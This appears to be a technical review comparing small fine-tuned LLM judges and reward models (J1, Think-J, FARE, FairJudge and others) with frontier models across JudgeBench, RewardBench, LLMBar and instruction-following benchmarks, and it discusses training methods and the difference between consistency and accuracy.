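J1's gain on JudgeBench depends heavily on how the base model is tested. *J1* reports 32.3% for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, but Tan and colleagues measured 40.9% with a different prompt and a more lenient rule for ties. After training, J1 scores 42.0%, barely above their figure and well below the 53.4% of Skywork's critic, which started from the same model and writes only a verdict. A small judge can evidently score well without RL or written reasoning, and the choice of training pairs may matter more.

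RM-R1 and JudgeLRM, two other judges from 2025, also use RL. RM-R1 starts from Qwen models already trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Xu and colleagues list JudgeBench scores of 46.9% for its 14-billion-parameter version and 54.3% for its 32-billion-parameter version, but not the scores of their starting models, so these figures don't show how much judge training added. Huang, He and colleagues tried a reward modelled on JudgeLRM's, which depends partly on the gap between the judge's scores for the two responses. It gave lower RewardBench scores than rewarding the verdict (81.3% against 84.1% for Llama 3 8B, and 82.0% against 85.3% for Qwen2.5 7B).

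### What a few hundred examples from a teacher can do

Think-J combines distillation with RL. Huang, He and colleagues started with 10,000 validated preference pairs and kept those that the judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. They then removed near-duplicates and doubtful labels, which left 707 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an evaluation of each pair, and the researchers kept its closing explanation but not the long reasoning before it.

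After SFT on these examples, the researchers trained the judge further on the verdicts in a larger preference dataset, for about 9,800 examples in all. They tried GRPO and a version of DPO in which a second model, the critic, receives a verdict and writes an argument for it. The critic argues for the wrong verdict when the judge is right, which gives a negative example, and for the right verdict when the judge is wrong, which gives a positive one. GRPO did better by 0.9 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen.

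The next table shows accuracy (in per cent) on RewardBench's hard chat pairs and its maths and coding pairs, before and after training.

| Judge | Base model | Hard chat | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | 44.7 → 80.3 | 63.4 → 76.4 |
| Think-J, 707 examples only | Llama 3 8B | 44.7 → 67.1 | 63.4 → 64.2 |
| Think-J, complete | Llama 3 8B | 44.7 → 74.3 | 63.4 → 77.8 |
| Think-J, 707 examples only | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 → 75.2 | 77.3 → 74.5 |
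| Think-J, complete | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 → 78.6 | 77.3 → 80.4 |
| EvalPlanner | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1 → 84.0 | 74.7 → 79.3 |
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1 → 80.3 | 74.7 → 83.9 |

Every complete method improved accuracy more on the hard chat pairs than on maths and code. On hard chat, the 707 examples alone gave Llama three quarters of its eventual gain and Qwen more than four fifths. On maths and code, they barely helped Llama and slightly lowered Qwen's score, and nearly all the improvement came from the later training. A judge can apparently learn from a few hundred good explanations to check whether a response follows the instruction, but it needs more than that to learn to find errors in a solution.

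These results also support the view that the early judges were weak on adversarial pairs because of their training data rather than their size. The untrained models here are nearly as bad as those judges were, and training fixes most of the problem without adding parameters. However, training can make a judge less accurate on ordinary pairs. EvalPlanner's accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs fell from 92.7% to 85.5%, perhaps because it had learned to mark down the more appealing response, while J1's stayed at about 93%.

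### Reward models and clean data

Reward models learn from preference pairs without any written evaluation. The usual method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

where $s(y_w)$ is the score of the preferred response and $s(y_l)$ that of the other one. The loss falls as the gap between the scores widens in the right direction. Since the label is the only thing the model learns from, wrong labels do direct damage.

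Huang, He and colleagues measured this by sorting HH-RLHF, an older set of human preferences, into four groups by estimated label quality. They then trained a reward model and a Think-J judge on each group. On the two cleaner groups, the reward model did as well as the judge or better. On the other two its accuracy collapsed, in places to below chance, while the judge's stayed fairly stable. (The quality estimates came from another reward model's scores, so the groups may also differ in how obvious the better response is.)

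Training on good data didn't guarantee an accurate reward model. With the same HelpSteer2 data that Think-J used, a Llama 3 8B reward model scored 83.9% on RewardBench, close to Think-J's 84.1%, but a Qwen2.5 7B reward model scored 77.3%, 8 points below Think-J. The two reward models differed by 30 points on maths and code.

### FARE: large-scale training on a judge's own evaluations

Most of these judges learned from fewer than 25,000 pairs, but Xu and colleagues at Salesforce trained FARE (Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators) on 2.5 million examples. FARE, released in October 2025, is a pair of judges with 8 and 20 billion parameters. A third of the training examples are pairwise comparisons. In the rest, the judge finds the first wrong step in a solution, checks an answer with or without a reference answer, or rates a single response.

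About 1.4 million examples come from existing datasets, including OffsetBias, with labels from people and frontier models. The researchers created the rest in two ways. For tool use, a program inserted errors into correct function calls, such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type. For questions with known answers, 12 models from six families wrote up to 20 responses per question, and the researchers sorted these into right and wrong to make correctness pairs. Using many models should keep the judge from learning only one model's typical mistakes.

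Training then runs in rounds:

1. The current judge writes four evaluations of each example in a new batch (50,000 examples for the smaller model, 250,000 for the larger).
2. Evaluations with a wrong verdict are dropped. One of the remaining evaluations is kept at random, and examples with no right verdict are discarded.
3. SFT on the kept evaluations produces the judge for the next round.

At these batch sizes, one pass through the data takes about 50 rounds for the smaller judge and 10 for the larger.

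The filter checks only the verdict. On a pairwise comparison, a judge that guessed four times would be right at least once 94% of the time, so some kept evaluations must reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. Part of the training avoids this problem because the researchers removed the explanation from 40% of the kept evaluations for the smaller model and 60% for the larger, so that the judge also learned to give a verdict directly.

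They also sorted each batch so that the judge trained first on examples it had judged correctly in all four attempts and last on those it had judged correctly in only one. This made no real difference to pairwise comparison, but raised the smaller judge's score for finding wrong steps from 53.4 to 58.0.

### How much did FARE gain over its starting models?

FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. FARE-8B has a less direct history. The researchers found the released Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they went back to Qwen3-8B-Base, the version without instruction training. They first fine-tuned it on evaluations written by the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and used the result, Qwen3-8B-ColdStart, as FARE-8B's starting point. (One sentence in the paper's appendix says that FARE-8B started from gpt-oss-20B, which looks like a slip for FARE-20B.)

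| Test | Qwen3-8B as released | Qwen3-8B-ColdStart | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (consistent) | 52.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench (consistent) | 43.6 | 40.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| PPE Correctness (one order) | 64.8 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench (one order) | 79.9 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call (consistent) | 64.8 | 59.7 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
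| Verdicts that agree between orders | 74.0 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 77.8 | 82.9 |

FARE-20B gained 4.9 points on JudgeBench, or 17 of 350 pairs. If we treat the two scores as independent, this gain could be due to chance. The 6.5-point gain on ReasoningJudgeBench is more convincing because that test has 1,483 pairs, although the test and FARE's training data both draw on the ReClor logic problems.

The biggest gains, 15 and 21 points, are on When2Call, which tests whether a response was right to call a tool, ask a follow-up question, answer directly or refuse. FARE's training data includes preference pairs from the When2Call project, so this is close to an in-domain test.

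On JudgeBench, FARE-8B scored 7.4 points higher than ColdStart, the model its training started from, but only 3.4 points higher than the publicly available Qwen3-8B. It scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. The gain over ColdStart is the right measure of what the training did, but someone choosing a judge would care more about the comparison with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was run without its thinking mode and gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, so the results don't show whether FARE would beat either model with more reasoning enabled.

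FARE-8B did better on all five tests when told to skip the explanation, and its JudgeBench score rose to 60.0%. Without the explanation, FARE-20B's JudgeBench score fell to 62.0%, and its PPE Correctness score fell from 74.4% to 68.9%. Writing an explanation seems to help the larger model but may, on balance, make the smaller one less accurate.

### Why avoid a teacher?

Xu and colleagues avoid teacher-written evaluations because the teacher's text differs from what the smaller model would write. A small model trained on that text learns to continue the teacher's reasoning, but in use it has to continue its own, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. Training on the model's own successful evaluations avoids this mismatch. The researchers also note that results depend heavily on the choice of teacher. They rejected reinforcement learning because it is expensive and hard to run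 reliably on millions of examples.

This argument is plausible, but the FARE paper doesn't test it by training FARE on a teacher's evaluations of the same examples. FARE mostly avoids copying a stronger model's explanations, but it still relies on stronger models. FARE-8B's first round of training used a teacher, some of the labels came from frontier models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote some of the responses.

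Think-J provides some evidence on the other side. RL alone raised Llama 3 8B from 68.8% to 80.8% on RewardBench. Training first on the 707 teacher-written examples, which had short explanations, raised the result to 84.1%. Training first on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning gave 78.7%, lower than RL alone, which fits the concern about mismatch. Explanations from DeepSeek-V3 also worked much less well than those from R1.

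General distillation from a reasoning model is a weaker substitute for judge training. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning, presumably few of them about judging. In *J1*'s tests, the 8-billion-parameter version beat the ordinary Llama on RM-Bench (69.3% against 54.0%) and PPE Correctness (58.4% against 54.7%), but not on JudgeBench (30.5% against 32.3%).

Think-J also raises a doubt about FARE's method. Huang, He and colleagues trained judges by SFT on correct evaluations alone, much as FARE does, and Llama scored 74.8% on RewardBench and Qwen 79.8%. When training also used wrong evaluations as negative examples, they scored 84.1% and 85.3%. FARE may make up for the lack of negative examples by using far more data and generating new evaluations each round, but no experiment has compared the two approaches at the same scale.

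### Should a judge write its own reference answer?

J1 prompts the judge to include a reference answer "when helpful", and during RL the judge learns to write one and compare the responses with it. Xu and colleagues avoid this. They argue that a wrong reference can badly mislead the judge, and that writing a reference replaces the fairly easy task of checking an answer with the harder task of producing one. Writing a reference also takes time, which matters when a judge has to rank many responses.

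Neither *J1* nor the FARE paper directly tests the effect of asking for a reference answer. *J1* compares two prompts, but both allow a reference answer. FARE's prompt doesn't ask for one, but gpt-oss-20B reasons before it responds and may well solve the problem while doing so.

The best evidence comes from judges without this training. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, giving a judge its own answer as a reference helped on questions it could answer and hurt on the rest. By their figures, the reference helps Qwen 2.5 7B overall if it can answer more than about a sixth of the questions, and GPT-4o if it can answer more than about a third. The threshold is higher, about half, in Lin and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro.

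A reference answer should help a small judge on questions of ordinary difficulty and hurt it on very hard ones. RL might train the judge to write one only when it helps, because references that lead to wrong verdicts earn no reward. That would favour J1's approach, but the judge would have to detect when its own answer is unreliable, and nobody has measured whether J1 learns to do this.

### More correct, or only more consistent?

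Training can raise a judge's consistent accuracy by making it choose the better response more often or change its verdict less often when the responses are swapped. If average accuracy stays the same, each percentage-point drop in the share of pairs where the verdict depends on order raises consistent accuracy by half a point.

Sage, the test suite in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025), measures the second kind of improvement. It has 650 questions with six responses each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of them in both orders. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six responses, so they are close in quality. The table shows how often each judge's two verdicts on a pair conflicted in that version.

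| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 68.7% | 75.7% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 64.3% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 76.5% | 59.2% |
| Skywork Critic 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 44.0% |

Five of the six judges became more consistent. The sixth, JudgeLRM 3B, got worse, and the researchers suggest it was too small to handle flaws in its training data. For comparison, when different people judged the two orders of the responses, their verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of a sample of these pairs.

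The Sage paper concludes that fine-tuned judges usually make better judgements, but Sage can't establish that because it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A judge that always chose the longer response would score almost perfectly. The paper reports a strong rank correlation (0.80) between inconsistency on Sage's easy version and errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, but all 13 judges in that comparison were prompted rather than fine-tuned. Generally stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, but training might improve one without the other.

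*J1* reports its 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy for each order of the two responses, so both kinds of improvement can be estimated. Each average below is the mean accuracy across the two orders.

| Training and test | Consistent accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, PPE Correctness | 30.2 → 39.1 | 54.4 → 58.8 |
| Standard reward, JudgeBench | 32.3 → 42.0 | 54.9 → 57.3 |
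| Consistency reward, PPE Correctness | 30.2 → 43.9 | 54.4 → 58.3 |
| Consistency reward, JudgeBench | 32.3 → 45.4 | 54.9 → 58.5 |

With the standard reward, average accuracy rose by 4.4 points on PPE Correctness (half the gain in consistent accuracy) and 2.4 points on JudgeBench (a quarter of the gain in consistent accuracy). The published rates of changed verdicts don't quite match these averages and imply a gain of about 5 points on both tests. The JudgeBench gain could be due to chance, but the PPE Correctness gain is too large for that, given the number of pairs.

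The judge receives the consistency reward only if it picks the correct response in both orders. On PPE Correctness, the reward raised the standard version's consistent accuracy by nearly 5 points but not its average accuracy, which means the judge became less sensitive to response order without getting better at finding the correct response.

A version of J1 that scores responses separately shows the same pattern. Its JudgeBench score rose from 46.3% to 57.7%, but ties fell from 26.9% to 8.0%. If each tie counts as half right, accuracy rose only from about 59.8% to 61.7%.

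FARE's results are similar. The share of order-dependent verdicts, averaged over its pairwise tests, fell by 9.7 points for FARE-8B and 5.1 for FARE-20B. If it fell by that much on JudgeBench, more consistent verdicts account for about two thirds of FARE-8B's 7.4-point gain and half of FARE-20B's 4.9-point gain. The remaining 2.5 points or so for each judge would be a gain in accuracy averaged over both response orders. That is close to the 3.3 and 2.7 points they gained on PPE Correctness, where each pair appears in only one order.

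Consistency is still valuable because a user can rely more on a single verdict. But a user who runs the judge on both orders of a pair and discards contradictory verdicts gets much of that benefit without training the judge.

### FairJudge, and tests on adversarial pairs

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines SFT, DPO and GRPO to train one judge. It starts from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and uses 16,000 training examples built from JudgeLM's data. SFT teaches the judge to apply a written rubric. DPO trains it to prefer a stronger teacher's evaluations over those of a weaker judge swayed by order, length or formatting. GRPO is meant to make the judge's separate scores agree with its pairwise verdicts. However, the reward formula in the appendix mostly compares each output with the labelled scores, so this stage is closer to J1's RL than the description suggests.

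FairJudge agreed with PandaLM's human labels on 76.8% of pairs, compared with 69.6% for its base model. The macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "first", "second" and "tie", rose much more, from 54.1 to 72.2, probably in part because the judge learned when to call a tie. Removing any one of the three training stages lowered agreement by 1 to 3 points, which is too little to rank the stages on a test of 999 pairs.

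On JudgeLM's test, FairJudge reached 78.8% agreement, up from 73.8% for its base model, but the original JudgeLM-7B scored 78.0% in the same comparison. Both judges were trained on JudgeLM's data, with labels from GPT-4. On RewardBench, which is less similar to the training data, FairJudge beat its base model by 2.7 points.

Yang and colleagues don't report results on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, so it is unclear whether removing biases in training made FairJudge less likely to prefer polished wrong answers. FARE was tested on this kind of pair only in RM-Bench, where training added about 1 point to already high scores. J1 and Think-J were tested on both RM-Bench and the hard chat pairs. None of the four studies reports separate results for LLMBar's adversarial subsets, so their judges can't be compared directly with the early judges that failed on those subsets.

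## How large is the gap to frontier models now, and where does it remain?

The size of the gap depends on what the judge has to do. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, a reward model with 8 billion parameters now matches Google's Gemini 3 Flash at about 88% accuracy. On JudgeBench, FARE-20B was 20 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 in October 2025, but a newer model with 27 billion parameters and no judge training has since come within 3 to 11 points. The widest remaining gap is in ranking responses to long, detailed instructions, where small judges do little better than guessing and Gemini 3 Flash gets about three quarters of the comparisons right.

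### FARE against GPT-5

Xu and colleagues ran the two FARE judges, GPT-5 and several other models on the same five tests. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and an asterisk marks consistent accuracy. The two tests without an asterisk show each pair in only one order.

| Judge | JudgeBench* | ReasoningJudgeBench* | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | When2Call* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 79.6 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 75.8 |
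| gpt-oss-120B | 70.3 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 59.7 | 51.5 | 80.7 | 92.3 | 50.0 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 57.1 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 76.7 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| FARE-20B's gap to GPT-5 | 20.6 | 22.5 | 12.6 | 3.3 | −0.9 |
| FARE-8B's gap to GPT-5 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 23.2 | 14.6 | −4.5 |

The gap is widest on JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, where GPT-4o wrote both responses and the judge often has to work out the answer itself. It is smaller on PPE Correctness, whose responses come from weaker models and probably contain more obvious mistakes. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from small differences in content, FARE-20B is almost level with frontier models. FARE-8B is still behind them, both on RM-Bench and on the benchmarks where the judge has to work out the answer.

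When2Call, the tool-use test, is the only one where the small judges lead. FARE-20B's lead of 0.9 points is well within sampling error on 900 pairs. When FARE-20B skips its explanation, its score rises to 89.1% and its lead grows to 13 points. But this is close to an in-domain test for FARE, and a prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 81.0% without any judge training. The result shows that training can make a small judge very good at a specific, well-defined kind of decision, but not that small judges are generally better at evaluating tool use.

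ProcessBench is one of two tests in the same paper that don't involve comparing responses. The judge has to find the first wrong step in a maths solution. FARE-20B scored 84.4, GPT-5 84.6 and FARE-8B 63.5. The close scores are only weak evidence that FARE-20B matches GPT-5, because ProcessBench no longer separates strong models well. OpenAI's older and smaller o1-mini scored 87.9, higher than GPT-5.

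On VerifyBench, the judge checks an answer against a correct reference answer. FARE-20B scored 95.0% on the standard version and 85.1% on the hard one, compared with 96.1% and 90.5% for GPT-5. FARE-8B was 3 points behind GPT-5 on the standard version and 12 behind on the hard one. These gaps are much smaller than those on JudgeBench, which fits the earlier finding that most of the difference between strong and weak judges disappears once they have the right answer.

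### Contradictory verdicts and reasoning time

Some of the 20-point gap on JudgeBench arises because the test fails a judge on any pair where its verdict changes with the order of the responses. GPT-5 failed on 15.1% of the pairs. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders would be 92.4% if all of those failures were changed verdicts, and 84.9% if none were. FARE-20B changed its verdict on 17.1% of pairs, averaged over several tests. If the same rate held on JudgeBench, its average accuracy there would be about 73%, and the gap in average accuracy would be between 12 and 20 points.

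GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, trails GPT-5 by 6 points on PPE Correctness but by 25 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench's pairs are harder, but GPT-5-nano probably also changes its verdict often when the order of the responses is swapped. FARE-20B beats GPT-5-nano by 4.6 points on JudgeBench but trails it by 6.3 on PPE Correctness, so which is the better judge depends on whether the user runs each pair in both orders.

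The judges also differed in how much they reasoned. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its default setting, medium, and the gpt-oss models at low. They chose base models for FARE that reason briefly or not at all, because they wanted a fast judge. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of size and reasoning time. On JudgeBench's reasoning pairs, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 20 points, as much as FARE-20B's whole deficit.

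Repeating the judgement is one way to give a small judge more computation. Xu and colleagues sampled 32 verdicts per pair on PPE Correctness and took the majority. FARE-20B gained at most 3.3 points on any subject, and its accuracy on the programming questions fell from 59.3% to 57.3%. Voting cancels random errors, but it can't help when the judge makes the same mistake most of the time.

### JudgeBench scores in 2026

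Two papers from 2026 report much higher JudgeBench scores for small models. The first, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), comes from Apertus, a Swiss project that trains fully open language models. The project compared three prompted Qwen models as judges for scoring responses during training. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one server, scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 77.5% for the 235-billion-parameter model the project had been using, which needed four servers.

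Qwen3.6-27B judged 286 of the 350 pairs correctly (81.7%), compared with 297 (84.9%) for GPT-5. Its 84.0% score is higher because it is an average of four subject scores, so the 42 coding pairs count as much as the 154 knowledge pairs. Qwen3.6-27B got 124 of the knowledge pairs right, 74 of the 98 reasoning pairs, 50 of the 56 maths pairs and 38 of the 42 coding pairs.

The two models also did different tasks. Qwen3.6-27B rated each response separately for helpfulness, so the order of the responses couldn't affect its verdicts. GPT-5 compared the responses in both orders and lost credit for any contradiction. GPT-5's lead in average accuracy could be from 3 to 11 points. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance on 350 pairs.

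The second paper, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026), is mainly about a new kind of judge that performed close to chance. One of its comparison models, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, scored 76.4% on JudgeBench.

The reward model might have scored higher on JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs alone. The test seems to have also included the 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all five judges that Tan and colleagues tested scored lower on Claude's pairs. Nandakishore set aside 30% of each test for calibration, which would leave 245 of the GPT-4o pairs, or 434 of the combined 620. The confidence interval for the new judge's score, 42.6% to 51.8%, is too narrow for 245 pairs and would fit about 450, which is close to the combined number.

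| Judge | Published score | Pairs | How it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 350 by GPT-4o | Compared responses in both orders; contradictions count as wrong |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untuned | 84.0% (81.7% if all pairs count equally) | The same 350 | Rated each response separately |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 76.4% | Probably 434, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scored each response separately |
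| FARE-20B | 64.3% | 350 by GPT-4o | Compared responses in both orders; contradictions count as wrong |

Nandakishore also ran two prompted judges. Qwen3-8B scored 61.1%, and Qwen3-32B, which the paper calls the strong judge, scored 61.5%. Both were limited to 64 tokens per answer, too few to work through a problem. The reward model's 15-point lead over Qwen3-32B therefore shows only that it beats a larger model without room to reason.

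Nandakishore's tests and the FARE paper both score Qwen3-8B, so its results can be used to compare their measures. In Nandakishore's tests, always choosing the first response scores 50%, so the scores are accuracies averaged over both response orders. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 21.9% of items when the order changed. Subtracting half of that from its score suggests that its consistent accuracy, the share of items it judges correctly in both orders, would be about 50%. The FARE paper reports 52.3%, so the two published scores probably reflect about the same ability, although they are 9 points apart.

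Even after these adjustments, small models have clearly improved. In early 2025, o3-mini scored 80.9% on JudgeBench after long reasoning, far ahead of any small judge. Qwen3.6-27B now has about the same total. It scores 13 points higher than o3-mini on knowledge, about the same in maths, 10 points lower in coding and 14 points lower on the reasoning puzzles. Small models have improved most in coding, where the Skywork reward models of 2024 got only 21 of the 42 pairs right, no better than guessing, and Qwen3.6-27B got 38.

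The Skywork reward model scored higher than Qwen3.6-27B on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. On RM-Bench, the reward model scored 92.3%, Qwen3.6-27B 83.3% and GPT-5 93.8%. On RewardBench 2, the reward model scored 87.6% without the ties subset, while Qwen3.6-27B averaged 76.5% over all six subsets. These averages are calculated differently, and a score of 45.6% on precise instructions lowers Qwen3.6-27B's. But even without ties and precise instructions, Qwen3.6-27B averaged only 81.6% over the other four subsets. Training on preference data seems to give the reward model an advantage when the judge must recognise a generally good answer, while the larger and newer model is better at finding the correct solution.

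The wording of the prompt can affect a judge's accuracy as much as the choice of model. Xu, Turki and colleagues tested the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong response. It got 67.9% right when asked to rate helpfulness and 80.4% when asked to rate truthfulness. Qwen3.6-27B scored 80.9% with the helpfulness prompt. Someone comparing the two models across papers without checking the prompts could therefore find a gap of 13 points or almost none.

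### LLMBar's adversarial pairs, three years later

The early fine-tuned judges scored between 25% and 31% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and GPT-4 scored 73%. Wen and colleagues tested newer models on the same pairs for comparison with their own benchmark, *IF-RewardBench*. They showed each pair once, in random order, with a prompt that prioritized instruction following. The next table gives the results on these pairs and on three newer tests of instruction following.

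| Judge | LLMBar, adversarial (%) | RewardBench 2, precise instructions (%) | IFBench (%) | IF-RewardBench (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (671B) | 88.1 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 88.1 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7 | 40.0 | 60.1 | 0.097 |
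| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1 | 29.4 | 55.2 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 33.1 | 57.7 | 0.000 |

On 319 LLMBar pairs, the Skywork reward model got two fewer right than Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3-8B, which has no judge training, is 10 points behind Gemini, a gap too large to be chance. But it scores higher than the 71.2% that GPT-4 got on the same pairs in 2023 with the simplest prompt. The better small judges mostly no longer have the weakness that made the early fine-tuned judges look so bad.

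Frontier models have improved much less on LLMBar, partly because there is little room left. GPT-4o already scored 85.9% in Jeong and colleagues' tests. Careful readers agreed with each other on only 95% of the pairs they checked, so a perfect judge might not score much higher than that. LLMBar is still useful for identifying a weak judge, but not much use for deciding which of two good judges is better.

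### Responses to long instructions

The small judges are much further behind on the other three tests in the table. On RewardBench 2's precise-instruction cases, where guessing would score 25%, Gemini 3 Flash is 15 points ahead of the Skywork reward model and 39 ahead of Qwen3-8B. On IFBench, which uses pairs, Gemini leads the reward model by 17 points.

On *IF-RewardBench*, where the judge ranks several responses to the same instruction, Wen and colleagues measured how well each ranking fits the correct comparisons with Kendall's correlation. If there are no ties, and $C$ comparisons come out in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order, then

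$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}, \qquad \text{share in the right order} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

By this conversion, Gemini 3 Flash gets about 76% of the comparisons right, DeepSeek-V3.2 64%, the Skywork reward model 57% and Qwen3-8B 55%. Guessing would get 50%. (The published figures use a version of $\tau$ that adjusts for ties, so these percentages are approximate.)

On LLMBar, by contrast, the first three of those judges are within a point of each other. LLMBar's instructions are short, and the wrong response usually answers a different question. In *IF-RewardBench*, the worse response may break only one of several requirements, which are sometimes spread over several turns of a conversation. The responses to a given instruction also all come from one model, so they tend to be similar in style and quality. A judge therefore has to check specific details rather than rely on a general sense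 of which answer is better.

Wen and colleagues also gave the prompted judges the list of requirements and had them mark each one as met or not. Gemini 3 Pro reached a correlation of 0.609, GPT-5.1 0.525 and Qwen3-8B 0.230, compared with 0.755 for people. Qwen3-8B mainly fails by overlooking violations. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.28 for broken requirements, compared with 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro. For requirements that the response did meet, Qwen3-8B scored 0.85 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.91. However, responses met about 75% of the requirements overall, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would also score about 0.85.

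More computation helped only a little. Without the checklist, Qwen3-32B's correlation was 0.106 with thinking mode off and 0.129 with it on. A majority vote over five runs raised it to 0.165, which is still less than a third of Gemini 3 Flash's correlation.

Some of the difference arises because small judges don't seem to apply the convention that a system prompt (a developer's standing orders to a chatbot) overrides the user. The two conflict in about a fifth of the instructions that have a system prompt. In one example, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks on why Algiers is the best place for a holiday. The benchmark counts the response that follows the system prompt as better. On these conflicts, the Skywork reward model's correlation was −0.489 and Qwen3-32B's was −0.454, so both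 usually preferred the response that followed the user. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.161, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a very large model, did as badly as the small ones.

A developer could fix that by stating the rule in the prompt, at least for a judge that follows instructions. But the gap is even larger on single-turn instructions, where no such conflict can arise. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.589 on these, and the Skywork reward model scored 0.153.

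The gap can matter less in practice than these correlations suggest. Wen and colleagues had the judges choose the best of eight responses to each of 300 new prompts from a chat platform. Gemini 3 Flash's choices met 85.4% of the requirements, compared with 81.7% for the reward model's choices and 81.6% for Qwen3-8B's. When most of the eight responses are decent, even a poor judge will usually pick an acceptable one.

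### Code

Small judges used to be weakest on code, and their improvement seems to come largely from reasoning before answering. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang et al.) found that small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B can beat non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. All 26 judges tested were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, such as response order, variable names and misleading comments.

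Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B on 15,000 more pairs, all about code, and measured consistent accuracy on the same benchmark. Choosing between two programs, or between two repairs of a program, was fairly easy for all the models, but choosing between two test cases was very hard, and even gpt-oss-120B scored only 32%. On these pairs, the original FARE training had added 11.7 points to gpt-oss-20B's score, and the code training added another 10.5. The resulting judge beat gpt-oss-120B on average over the three tasks.

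To judge a test case, a model has to predict a program's output for a given input by following the computation step by step. Judging a whole program leaves more room for shortcuts, such as noticing that one solution ignores a special case. All 42 coding pairs in JudgeBench consist of whole programs, so Qwen3.6-27B's 90.5% on them probably overstates how well it would judge test cases.

### Preferences with no right answer

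When both responses are acceptable, whether a judge is right depends on whose preferences it is compared with. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 prompted judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets, most of them labelled by human or AI preferences. On average, the judges agreed with the labels only 66.5% of the time.

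Larger models agree with the labels slightly more often on these pairs, and training increases agreement by about as much. The next table shows the percentage agreement for three Qwen3.5 models.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 256 examples per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Fine-tuned on all training examples | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 |

After full training, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the labels more often than the untrained 27-billion-parameter one. Training on a few hundred examples per dataset made almost no difference. The test was in-domain, since the training and test pairs came from the same 17 datasets, but judge training still did much better here than on correctness pairs.

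The likely reason is that judges mostly detect the same attributes in a response but weigh them differently. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges preferred different responses overall, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The researchers then left the judges unchanged and used the labels only to learn a weight for each attribute. Agreement with the labels rose for all 21 judges, from 66.5% to 72.0% on average. A frontier model has no special advantage in predicting how much a particular group of users cares about brevity, so a small judge that has learned this from examples can make up for some of its other weaknesses.

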